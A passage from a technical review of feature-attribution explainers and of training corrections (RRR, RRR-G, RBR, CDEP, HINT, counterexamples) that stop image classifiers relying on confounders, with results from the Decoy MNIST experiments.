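Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many of these differences follow a common pattern. They prove that eight popular explainers all fit a simple linear model $g$ to the network $f$ around the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is a random change to the input and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between the two models. The explainers differ in how they change the input and in what they match.

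| Explainer | Change to the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | Add noise that shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Add noise of a fixed size | Gradients |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Add noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | Multiply the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Multiply the whole input by a number just below 1 | Gradients |
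| LIME | Set random groups of features to zero, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Set random groups of features to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | Outputs |

In the ReLU example, shrinking noise around $x = 2$ stays in the flat region, but multiplying 2 by numbers between 0 and 1 gives some inputs where the function slopes. The table also fits the 2022 practitioner study's results on tabular data, where input gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients. Grad-CAM does not fit the framework.

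Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However accurate an explanation is for one set of changes, its largest error on some other set is at least as big as the worst error of the best possible linear model. Only a linear network avoids this. No held-out explainer can therefore be a neutral check on every kind of change.

The same problem affects tests of faithfulness. On a network that predicted life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, Han and colleagues altered the features that each explainer had ranked lowest and measured how much the output changed. Explainers that multiply by the input or switch features off did best when the features were set to zero, while input gradients and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added. A test that deletes features by setting them to zero therefore favours the first group.

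Han and colleagues choose between explainers by checking whether each one recovers the weights of a linear model. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME do, while the others return the weights multiplied by the input. A small modification lets integrated gradients and gradient times input recover the weights too. Han and colleagues recommend the first three methods and these two modified versions for continuous data. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion remain unreliable on continuous data even after a similar modification, so Han and colleagues recommend them only for binary data.

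### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, apply the opposite standard to linear models. They require a good score to be proportional to the weight times the value, so input gradients fail. The two standards suit different purposes. The product $wx$ describes what the feature contributed to this prediction, while $w$ describes how the output would respond if the feature changed. A person who wants to remove a confounder needs $w$ to be zero, because a confounder whose value is 0 in this image contributes nothing to the prediction but can still mislead the network on the next image.

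Koenen and Wright trained neural networks on simulated tables in which the target was a sum of separate effects plus noise, so they knew what each feature contributed. In one set of simulations, with 12 features and 200 repetitions, they correlated each feature's scores with its true effects over 1,000 test cases. Input gradients and SmoothGrad did poorly, and for categorical features the correlation was sometimes negative. Scores from most other explainers correlated well with the true effects once the researchers centred the numerical features on zero and gave each category its own column.

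They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. Suppose a feature has a weight of 1 and an average value of 2. Its average score is 2 if the baseline is 0, but 0 if the baseline is the feature's own average. The two sets of scores still rise and fall together from case to case, so they correlate perfectly. But the feature's rank among the other features can change completely, and the study with practitioners compared explanations mainly by rank and by top features. The two studies are compatible because they measure different kinds of agreement.

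In another simulation, only 10 of 20 features affected the target, and Koenen and Wright checked whether each explainer ranked those 10 highest. Input gradients were nearly perfect for linear effects and categorical features. Explainers that approximate Shapley values with many baselines also did well, and those with a single baseline did worse. This test is more relevant to correcting a network, because the person making the correction needs to know whether the network uses the confounder at all.

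The simulations used only small, dense networks and had no correlated features or interactions. This limits what we can learn from them about confounders, which by definition correlate with the label and often with the features that should matter.

### Interactions and correlated features

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, study both of these complications. They use the function

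$$f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4$$

where $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. An explainer that considers $X_1$ alone averages over both values of $X_2$ and gives it a score of 0. An explainer that keeps all the other features in place gives it the whole interaction, $3x_1x_2$. Shapley values split the interaction evenly between the two features. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the three scores are 0, 3 and 1.5. If $X_1$ were a confounder, a penalty on its effect alone would do nothing, although the function relies on it.

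In the same example, $X_3$ is also 1 or −1, and $X_4$ is normally distributed around $X_3$. The score for $X_4$ depends on how the explainer fills in $X_3$. Marginal explainers ignore $X_4$ when they fill it in, so the score is $2x_4$. Conditional explainers use values of $X_3$ that are likely given $X_4$, which adds the expected value of $X_3$ given $X_4$ to the score. At $x_4 = 1$, the marginal score is 2 and the conditional score is about 2.76.

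This can make a successful correction look like a failure. If training removes the term $2X_4$, the marginal score falls to 0, but the conditional score is still 0.76 because $X_4$ still carries information about $X_3$. Similarly, a conditional explainer that uses the Decoy MNIST training images as reference data could keep highlighting the square after the network has stopped using it, because the shade still reveals the digit. Using reference images with random squares would avoid this.

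Herbinger and colleagues developed a method that divides the data into regions where explanations agree better. They tested it on hourly bicycle rentals with three types of model and ten features. Splitting the data into at most eight regions left 2–6% of the original disagreement in three of four comparisons between explainers, and 11–16% in the fourth. Some of the splits were also easy to interpret, such as one that separated working days, when rentals peaked at rush hour, from other days, when they peaked in the afternoon.

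This is evidence that disagreement can reflect a real property of the model or the data, but it is less clear how far the result extends. Herbinger and colleagues define disagreement so that it can only come from interactions or from how features are filled in, and their method chooses regions to reduce it, though they measured the reduction on separate test data. They compared importance scores and effect curves for tabular data, not attribution maps of images, and they note that smoothly varying effects may need many regions.

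### What a single score can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a family of explainers, including integrated gradients and SHAP, offers no guarantee that even one of two conflicting maps can be trusted. These explainers are complete, meaning that the scores add up to a difference in output. They are also linear, meaning that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

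Suppose a user sees a feature's score and has to decide which of two behaviours the network shows when that feature changes slightly. The network might ignore the change, for example, or respond to it. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all networks with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all networks with the second. For any rule that the user could apply to the score,

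$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches 0.5 on both, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing. The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the small range of interest. It also assumes that the family of networks can combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as moderately large ReLU networks can.

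The proof uses the fact that the score depends on what the function does far from the input. The function $f(x) = x/2$ and the ReLU example both get a score of 1 from integrated gradients at $x = 2$, but the first slopes there and the second is flat. Changing the function between the baseline and the input can combine any score with any local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a zero score for a confounder does not guarantee that the network ignores it. Input gradients do distinguish the two cases, but only for sufficiently small changes to the input.

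The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of polynomials, they proved that the score has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They then trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing when used to identify which features the output was sensitive to. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time, so it is weak evidence of how well explainers find a confounder that covers many pixels.

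The theorem concerns one explainer at a time and shows how little its score guarantees about the network. It doesn't quite prove that disagreement between explainers is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof of that. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about explanations of single predictions in general. Such explanations provide no tangible information about a complex function unless the user also knows that the function is simple or that the explanation is stable around the input.

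A correction penalises scores on many examples, so it can catch a dependence that a user looking at one map could miss. With $f(x) = |x - 1|$, integrated gradients give 0 at $x = 2$ but −0.5 at $x = 1.5$, so a marked example at $x = 1.5$ would show that the function depends on $x$. A correction is less likely to catch such a dependence when the confounder takes only a few values, like the ten shades of the squares in the Decoy MNIST training images.

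### When disagreement is informative

Sarpong and Commey's principle that disagreement is informative only between explainers with shared settings also covers the path and the rule for what the output means when features are missing. They propose four steps for investigating a conflict:

1. Confirm that both explainers explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or words.
2. Compare their baselines and the ways they treat missing features.
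3. Estimate the approximation error of each explainer by running it again with more samples or integration steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the earlier checks find no mismatch.

The choice between explaining a network's score and explaining its probability is easy to overlook. Suppose a two-class network converts a score of 10 into a probability with the usual logistic function. The gradient of the probability is about 22,000 times smaller than the gradient of the score, but the two maps look identical after rescaling. A squared penalty on the probability gradient, however, would be nearly 500 million times smaller than one on the score gradient, and would do almost nothing to correct a confident prediction.

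The four steps are useful, but the principle behind them is too strict. Disagreement between explainers with different settings can reveal something about the network, provided the reader knows the settings. At $x = 2$ in the ReLU example, the gradient is 0 and integrated gradients give 1. The two explainers don't share the settings that the principle requires, but together their scores show that the output is flat near the input and changed somewhere on the way from the baseline. Neither score alone shows both. The bicycle regions are another example.

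A person comparing two heatmaps often doesn't know which baselines or rules for missing features produced them, and may choose the map from a favourite explainer, as some practitioners in the 2022 study did. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for research papers, which covers the baseline, the approximation error, and whether the scores were clipped, smoothed or rescaled before display. This would help other researchers, but it would help a doctor with two conflicting maps of one scan only if the software showed the same information and explained what it meant for the decision.

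Someone correcting a network can resolve the conflict more directly by defining the question precisely and then running the network many times on altered inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. With a confounder, the question is which changes should not affect the output. If future images may lack the grey square, the person can remove it and record the output. If the squares may vary in shade, the person can try other shades. In the ReLU example at $x = 2$, removing the feature changes the output by 1, but changing it slightly has no effect, so both maps are right. If the feature may be absent when the network is in use, the network has a fault that a penalty on the input gradient at that point would not correct.

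## How a correction enters training: penalties, rewards and counterexamples

*Learning from Exemplary Explanations* (Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee, 2023) sorts existing methods by whether a person's mask enters training through the loss or through the data. A loss term that penalises the wrong region or rewards the right one constrains the maps of one explainer, while training on altered copies of the marked examples constrains the network's outputs.

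### Penalising input gradients

Ross and colleagues introduced the input-gradient penalty in 2017, and later papers call it RRR, after the title *Right for the Right Reasons*. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. If $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$, training minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

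The first two terms are the prediction loss and the explanation loss, and the third keeps the weights small. Examples without a mask add nothing to the explanation loss.

Ross and colleagues considered making the gradients large in relevant regions instead. They decided against it because a good network can have small gradients there when an example is far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked features, since people may mark them imprecisely.

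The penalty uses log probabilities, which worked best in practice. A network with two classes shows one advantage. If $s$ is the difference between the two scores and $p$ is the probability of the first class, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\bigl[\log p + \log(1-p)\bigr] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

When the network is confident, $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and the log version of the penalty acts on almost the full gradient of the score instead of the tiny gradient of the probability. But at $p = ½$ the log version is zero, however much the network relies on the feature. With more than two classes, effects can also cancel. If the network is confident that an image shows a 7, a pixel that raises the score for 1 and lowers the score for 4 by the same amount adds nothing to the penalty.

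Engineers usually choose a setting like $\lambda_1$ by measuring accuracy on validation data. This fails if the validation images also contain the confounder, because a network that relies on the confounder will do well on those images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the prediction loss and the explanation loss are roughly the same size. An error of a factor of ten in $\lambda_1$ made little difference to accuracy.

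They tested the penalty on small networks with two hidden layers. On Decoy MNIST, masking the squares in all the training images raised test accuracy from 55% to 96%, the same accuracy the network reached on ordinary MNIST. On the joined table of flower and cancer data, a network trained with the flower columns masked had almost the same accuracy with those columns as without them. Both tests altered or removed the confounder, so the results are evidence of behavioural transfer.

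Their third dataset, which has no such test, contains images of 5×5 pixels in four colours, and two rules separate the classes equally well. In the first class, the four corners share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all differ in colour. In the second, neither is true. The network learned the corner rule every time, and masking the corners made it switch to the other rule. This took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some masked images.

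Ross and colleagues confirmed that the network had switched rules by looking at where the input gradients were large, so they checked the correction with the same explanation method they had used to train it. Accuracy could not show which rule the network was using, because every image satisfied both rules or neither.

"Right for the Right Reasons" judged the agreement between input gradients and LIME by eye, without measuring it. Its network classified newsgroup posts as atheist or Christian with 94% accuracy. For these posts, input gradients also identified absent words that would have changed the prediction if added. LIME missed many words in long posts. It needs the number of words to highlight in advance, and with a fixed number of samples it may never remove some words.

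### Looking for other explanations without a mask

The penalty can also help when nobody knows what to mark. Ross and colleagues train a network normally, mask the features with the largest input gradients in each example, and train a new network that has to avoid them. They then add the second network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat:

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_{t+1} = A_t \cup M_c\bigl[\nabla_x f_{\theta_t}\bigr]$$

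Here $M_c$ selects every feature whose gradient is at least $c$ times the largest. With $c = 0.67$, it usually selects 2–5% of the features. The process ends when accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the resulting networks.

On the colour images, the first network used the corner rule and the second used the top-middle rule. The third did no better than guessing, as expected if the penalties had blocked both rules. But Ross and colleagues had raised $\lambda_1$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 for that network, and they warn that a penalty this large could have lowered accuracy by itself.

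On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to bring accuracy back to that of a network trained on ordinary digits, even though no one had marked the squares. By the last repetition, some networks had started using the squares again. On the newsgroup posts, test accuracy fluctuated between repetitions. The procedure is therefore better at producing candidate networks than at identifying the right one. It also depends on the explainer, because it can only steer a new network away from features that the previous network's input gradients revealed.

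### Counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, adds the correction to the training data. For each feature that the person marks as wrongly highlighted, it makes $c$ copies of the example with that feature altered and the label unchanged. Training then proceeds as usual, so the method never differentiates an explainer and works with any model that can learn from more examples.

Teso and Kersting give three ways to change the feature: replace it with a random value, replace it with a chosen alternative, or take the value from another training example of the same class. The last option would be a poor choice for Decoy MNIST. It would fill the corner of a 7 with the corner of another 7, which is either empty or has the same shade of grey, so no copy would show a 7 with the shade of another digit.

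They explain why the copies work with a linear classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes. Only examples on the edge of the margin determine its weights $w$, and all such examples of one class get the same output. If two copies $\bar x$ and $\bar x'$ both lie on the edge, then

$$w\cdot(\bar x - \bar x') = 0$$

The copies differ only in the marked feature, so its weight has to be zero. Copies beyond the edge don't force the weight to zero, so the method only approximates a ban on the feature.

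Counterexamples and gradient penalties can even have the same effect. Take a linear model trained on squared error, with weight $w$ on the confounder and an error of $r$ on some example. If each copy adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to the confounder, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared error on the copies is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r - w\varepsilon)^2\bigr] = r^2 + \sigma^2 w^2$$

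The extra term is a penalty on $w^2$, the squared input gradient. In a nonlinear network the two methods differ, because the gradient describes only the area close to an example, while a copy can be far from it.

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) compared them on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. They added grey squares to the images, as in Decoy MNIST, and used the same kind of network as Ross and colleagues.

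| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8% | 48.2% |
| 1 copy per image | 93.8% | 82.1% |
| 3 copies per image | 92.2% | 85.1% |
| 5 copies per image | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.8% | 85.3% |

A single copy of each image removed most of the damage. Five copies did half a percentage point better than the penalty, but they made the training set six times as large. Without any measure of variation between runs, this is best read as a tie. The table also has no result for a network trained on images without squares, so it does not show how much damage remained. The program altered the squares in all the training images, and the result did not depend on a person noticing them in a map.

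In another experiment, Teso and Kersting used the colour images and simulated a person who marked pixels that LIME had wrongly highlighted. The models were linear classifiers whose inputs recorded whether each pair of pixels had the same colour, so the researchers could read the rule from the weights instead of relying on a map. Counterexamples clearly moved a classifier that favours few non-zero weights toward the intended rule. They had little effect on one that spreads its weight over many features, which could fit the counterexamples and still use both rules. Even correct and complete marks may fail if the model can fit the resulting counterexamples without giving up the unwanted feature.

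### Other explainers in the penalty

RRR-G replaces the input gradients in RRR with Grad-CAM. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues introduced it in 2020, in their work with plant-disease experts. The typology by Friedrich and colleagues writes its loss as

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n \bigl(M_n\,\mathrm{norm}(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n))\bigr)^2$$

where the mask $M_n$ is 1 in the wrong region. Hagos and colleagues give the formula without the square. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so both versions push them toward zero, but the squared one pushes less and less as a score shrinks.

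The normalisation may matter more. Suppose it divides the map by its largest value, and the square and the digit both have a score of 3, so the square's normalised score is 1. If training raises the digit's score to 30, the square's normalised score falls to 0.1 and its squared penalty falls by a factor of 100, although its original score is still 3. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by relying more on the digit, without relying less on the square.

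RBR, short for "right for better reasons", adds influence functions. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2021. Its loss, in the form that Friedrich and colleagues give, is

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_{n,d}\bigl(M_{nd}\; I^{\text{influence}}_{nd}\; I^{\text{gradient}}_{nd}\bigr)^2, \qquad I^{\text{influence}} = \nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

The influence term measures how much changing a pixel in a training image would change what the network learns from that image. The gradient term is the ordinary input gradient. The loss multiplies the two, so it is zero wherever the input gradient is zero, and RBR cannot correct a flat region that RRR misses. According to Friedrich and colleagues, RBR's developers report faster convergence, better explanations and more resistance to adversarial inputs than with RRR.

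CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalisation) avoids gradients in the explanation. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, build it on contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen group of features $S$ through the network. At each layer, it splits the activations into a part $\beta$ that comes from the group and a part $\gamma$ that contains everything else. In a linear layer without a bias term, for example, $\beta$ is the sum of the terms that come from $S$. At the last layer, the two parts add up to the network's scores, and $\beta$ is the importance of the group. The loss compares it with a target $t$ that the person supplies, which is zero for a confounder:

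$$L_{\text{exp}} = \sum_n\sum_S \bigl\lVert \beta(x_{n,S}) - t_{n,S} \bigr\rVert_1$$

This lets the person specify more than they could with a mask of single pixels. Rieger and colleagues wanted a network to recognise coloured digits by shape instead of colour, so they penalised the importance of every pixel taken alone so that the network could use only combinations of pixels.

### Rewarding the right region

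HINT (human importance-aware network tuning) uses human data to train a network to rely on the relevant parts of a picture. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, developed it mainly for networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often answer from the question alone, and may answer that bananas are yellow when the ones in the picture are green. The human data came from an earlier project in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The data covered about 6% of the question dataset.

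The network divides each picture into regions around objects. HINT ranks the regions by how much people sharpened them, and again by the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each region's features, $P^r_i$:

$$\alpha_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o_{\text{correct}}}{\partial P^r_i}, \qquad L = \sum_{(r',\,r)\in\mathcal S}\bigl|\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r\bigr| + \lambda L_{\text{task}}$$

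The set $\mathcal S$ contains the pairs in which $r$ mattered more to people than $r'$ but the network ranks the two in the wrong order. The loss uses the order because the human scores run from 0 to 1 while the gradients have no fixed range. A confounder can keep a high score under this loss as long as the regions people used score higher.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on questions whose most common answers differ between training and test data. For questions about which sport a picture shows, the usual answer might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test. Accuracy rose by 7 percentage points to 46.7%.

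Selvaraju and colleagues then applied the same ranking loss and the same human data to the network's attention weights, which set how much each region contributes to later layers. The network's attention became more like people's, but it relied on the wording of the question as much as before. They explain that the later layers can ignore the regions that the attention selects. The rest of the set-up stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the choice of explainer can determine whether a correction changes behaviour.

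Friedrich and colleagues tested a simpler version, which compares the Grad-CAM map with a mask of the correct region:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \bigl(\mathrm{norm}(\text{Grad-CAM}(x_n)) - M_n\bigr)^2$$

They describe this as a reward, not a penalty, but if the loss covers the whole image, it also penalises highlighting outside the digit, where the mask is 0. That penalty was evidently weak, possibly because the square in Decoy MNIST takes up only 16 of the 784 pixels. Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square after the correction than before. Results for this version should not count for or against the original HINT, which uses rankings, other networks and other human data.

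Masks of either kind take a lot of work, and Hagos and colleagues cite a project that collected them for 3,000 chest X-rays. Their method needs only one good and one bad Grad-CAM map. It multiplies each X-ray by its map and trains the network to bring the result closer to the good example than to the bad one. The share of the relevant area that the maps highlighted rose only from 68.5% to 70.5%, and accuracy fell from 95% to 91%. The method measures distance pixel by pixel, so it also rewards similarities to one patient's X-ray that are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

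### Cost and tuning

Friedrich and colleagues timed the methods by training a small convolutional network on Decoy MNIST for 50 epochs on one graphics card. Ordinary training took 96 seconds.

| Method | Training explainer | Region in the mask | Main limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradients | Wrong | Needs second derivatives | 492 s |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | Wrong | Convolutional networks only | 291 s |
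| RBR | Influence functions and input gradients | Wrong | Slow and unstable | 1,009 s |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Wrong | Needs a way to split every layer | 451 s |
| HINT, simplified | Grad-CAM | Right | Convolutional networks only | 286 s |
| Counterexamples | None | Wrong | Needs a sensible way to alter the region | 178 s |

Input-gradient penalties are slow because the loss already contains a gradient, and training has to differentiate it again. Rieger and colleagues estimate that this more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP computes its scores in the forward pass, and they report that it needs only slightly more memory than ordinary training and is often orders of magnitude faster than gradient-based methods. But Friedrich and colleagues found that CDEP needed the most graphics memory of all the methods they tested and was only 8% faster than RRR. Differences in set-up may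 explain some of this disagreement. In their skin-cancer experiment, Rieger and colleagues trained only the last layers of a large network, which suits CDEP, while Friedrich and colleagues trained a small network from scratch.

The best value of $\lambda$ also varied, from 1 for RRR-G to 1,000,000 for CDEP on Decoy MNIST. RBR, HINT and CDEP sometimes fell to random guessing during training. Friedrich and colleagues chose each value by its accuracy on the test images, which have random squares. An engineer without unconfounded data could not do this, so the methods may be less accurate in practice than in these experiments.

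### What each kind of correction leaves open

Several sets of weights may predict the labels equally well and bring the training explainer's scores to zero on the marked examples. In that case, an explanation loss does not favour the ones that ignore the confounder. RRR, for instance, does not constrain the outputs that LIME records when it switches patches off, so only an experiment can show whether LIME's maps improve too.

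A map that improves while the network does not could also mislead people. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three training sessions with identical images and predictions. Without explanations, 6 students believed the system had learned the correct rule. This rose to 11 when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 2 when they did not. None of the students corrected anything, but their answers suggest that people would trust a corrected network because its map looks right.

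Counterexamples act on behaviour directly, because each copy trains the network to give the right output when the marked feature changes. They do not guarantee how it will respond to changes that the copies leave out. If the program gives each pixel of the grey square a random value, the copies contain speckled squares. The original images, with their plain grey squares, stay in the training data, so a network could learn to ignore the speckled squares while still using the plain ones. The results on Fashion-MNIST suggest that this mostly did not happen there. The copies also do not cover squares of a different size or new kinds of mark.

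Counterexamples show the same weakness when masks are incomplete. When Friedrich and colleagues marked only half of each square in Decoy MNIST, counterexamples raised test accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 20.0 for complete masks. The unmarked half remained in every copy, and its shade still revealed the digit. With RRR's penalty, the gain fell only from 19.9 points to 19.6. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so penalizing half of the square may also have weakened the network's response to the rest. Friedrich and colleagues therefore suggest combining counterexamples with a penalty.

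## Correcting through one explainer and checking with others: the decoy-image experiments

The direct way to learn how a correction affects held-out explainers is to correct a network and then compute those explainers' maps. Friedrich and colleagues did this for their 2022 typology, correcting networks with six methods on three image datasets and checking the results with input gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME. A 2023 paper by Friedrich and colleagues added scores for integrated gradients on two of the datasets. All but one of the Decoy MNIST scores that appear in both papers are identical, so the second paper does not independently confirm the first.

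### Networks, images and masks

For Decoy MNIST, the researchers used a network with two convolutional layers (20 and 50 filters of 5×5 pixels) and two fully connected layers. They applied the correction from the start of training and averaged every result over five runs. For counterexamples, they added one altered copy of each training image. They used the same network for Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which adds the same grey squares to small images of clothing.

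The third dataset, ISIC19, contains about 21,000 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Some show a coloured patch next to the lesion. These patches were there when the photographs were taken, so nobody controlled how they relate to the diagnosis or knows what other confounders the images contain. For this dataset, the researchers used VGG16, a much larger convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a big collection of everyday photographs.

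### How the wrong-reason score works

With $\phi_i$ as the map's score for pixel $i$, and $M_i$ equal to 1 on the confounder and 0 elsewhere, the wrong-reason score is

$$\mathrm{WR} = \frac{\sum_i M_i\, b_\alpha\bigl(\mathrm{norm}^+(\phi_i)\bigr)}{\sum_i M_i}$$

The function $\mathrm{norm}^+$ sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. The function $b_\alpha$ then turns every value above a threshold $\alpha$ into 1 and every other value into 0. Friedrich and colleagues suggest setting $\alpha$ to the average pixel value over all the maps of the test set.

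Suppose a confounder covers four pixels with scores of 6, 3, 1 and −4, and the largest score anywhere on the map is 10. The rescaled scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.2, two of the four pixels count as highlighted, so the wrong-reason score is 50%.

Rescaling gives the wrong-reason score the same weakness as the normalised Grad-CAM penalty. If training raises the largest score, which is on the digit, from 10 to 40, the wrong-reason score drops to 0% even though the confounder's scores have not changed.

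The score also leaves out negative evidence, like that of the fourth pixel. Suppose a network correctly recognises a 3 from its strokes, but is made less confident by a square whose shade was paired with 8 in training. LIME would give the square a negative score, so the wrong-reason score would be zero even though the network still responds to the square. Friedrich and colleagues warn that a score of zero does not establish that a network uses the right reasons.

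### Results on Decoy MNIST

The table gives wrong-reason scores and test accuracy as percentages. A network trained and tested on digits without squares reached 98.8% accuracy.

| Correction | Training explainer | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.1 | 41.3 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| RRR | Input gradients | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 98.8 |
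| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 97.4 |
| RBR | Influence functions and input gradients | 2.0 | 17.8 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 99.1 |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | 15.0 | 6.8 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 97.1 |
| HINT, simplified | Grad-CAM | 11.9 or 21.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 96.6 |
| Counterexamples | None | 7.3 | 19.0 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 98.9 |

RRR lowered the score by 66% for Grad-CAM and by 46% for LIME. RRR-G lowered the Grad-CAM score by 96%, but the scores for the three held-out explainers fell by only 44–49%. The corrections therefore carried over to other explainers' maps only partially and unevenly. Apart from HINT, every correction lowered the score of every held-out explainer by at least 28%.

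Friedrich and colleagues emphasised different sides of this result in their two papers, and the same numbers support both conclusions. In 2022, they concluded that a correction's effect extends beyond the explainer used in training but is reliable only for that explainer. In 2023, they concluded that a correction through one explainer does not generalise to all the others.

Counterexamples are a useful comparison because they use no explanation loss. They restored accuracy to 98.9% and lowered the scores by 68% for input gradients, 62% for Grad-CAM, 54% for integrated gradients and 38% for LIME. RRR lowered the Grad-CAM and LIME scores only slightly more. The simplest explanation is that the held-out maps changed because the network stopped relying on the square, as it would after any successful correction.

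RRR-G, which trains on Grad-CAM explanations, brought the Grad-CAM score down to 1.5%, compared with 14.7% for counterexamples, but its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower. Friedrich and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the training explainer. Anyone who compares corrections using that explainer will overrate the one trained on it.

Transfer also seems to depend on what the explainers measure. CDEP penalises contributions to the output. It lowered the score by 84% for integrated gradients, which also measure contributions, but by only 35% for input gradients, which measure sensitivity to small changes. On the clothing images, the reductions were 68% and 36%. Two small datasets are limited evidence, but the pattern fits the difference between a feature's contribution and its weight in a linear model.

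CDEP's gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because it was nearly as large when the masks marked an irrelevant part of the image. At least some of the gain may therefore come from the method's general effect on training rather than the information in the masks.

The one inconsistency between the two papers is HINT's score for input gradients, which is 11.9% in the typology and 21.9% in the later paper. Both give a standard deviation of 3.1, so one of the averages is probably a misprint. The higher figure is more plausible, because HINT barely changed the score for integrated gradients, and the later paper states that HINT alone does not improve the wrong-reason scores. This affects the evidence for transfer, because at 11.9% HINT would have cut the input-gradient score by about half, as RRR-G did, while at 21.9% it would have had almost no effect.

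### What a remaining LIME score of 32% means

Although RRR fully restored accuracy, LIME still highlighted 32.1% of the square on average. LIME scores whole image patches, so it probably highlighted most of the square in about a third of the images, rather than a third of it in every image.

The network may still respond to the square a little. A square could lower the probability of the correct digit from 0.99 to 0.90 without changing the prediction. Accuracy would stay the same, but LIME could detect the difference.

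LIME could also highlight the square in a network that ignores it. If every score in a map were random and evenly spread between −1 and 1, setting the negative scores to zero would give an average of 0.25. With that average as the threshold, 37.5% of the pixels would exceed it, so the wrong-reason score of any region would be about 37.5%. Real LIME maps are not pure noise, but a score of around a third can occur without any reliance on the confounder. LIME also switches patches off, which creates images unlike any in the training data, and the gap where the square used to be may change the network's output. Some explainers may also highlight a feature because it stands out visually, whether or not the network uses it.

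Grad-CAM could highlight a corner even if the network used only the digit. If the pooling layers halve the width of the grid, as they usually do, each cell in this network's last convolutional layer responds to a window of 14×14 pixels. A corner cell's window covers a quarter of the image and usually includes part of the digit, but Grad-CAM displays the cell's score over a block less than 4 pixels wide in the corner, almost exactly where the square is. This effect may account for some or all of the 13.3% that remained after RRR.

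In both papers, Friedrich and colleagues report the accuracy of a network trained without squares, but not its wrong-reason scores. Without those scores, readers cannot tell how much of the remaining 32.1% reflects reliance on the square. RRR would have removed 46% of the problem that LIME can detect if that network scored 0%, and 93% if it scored 30%.

The results suggest that the true floor may be well above zero. RRR, RRR-G, RBR, CDEP and counterexamples work in quite different ways, but the LIME scores after all five were between 32.1% and 37.9%. A shared floor would explain why the scores are so close. The five methods could also have left a similar amount of reliance on the square, though their accuracy makes this less likely for RRR, RBR and counterexamples.

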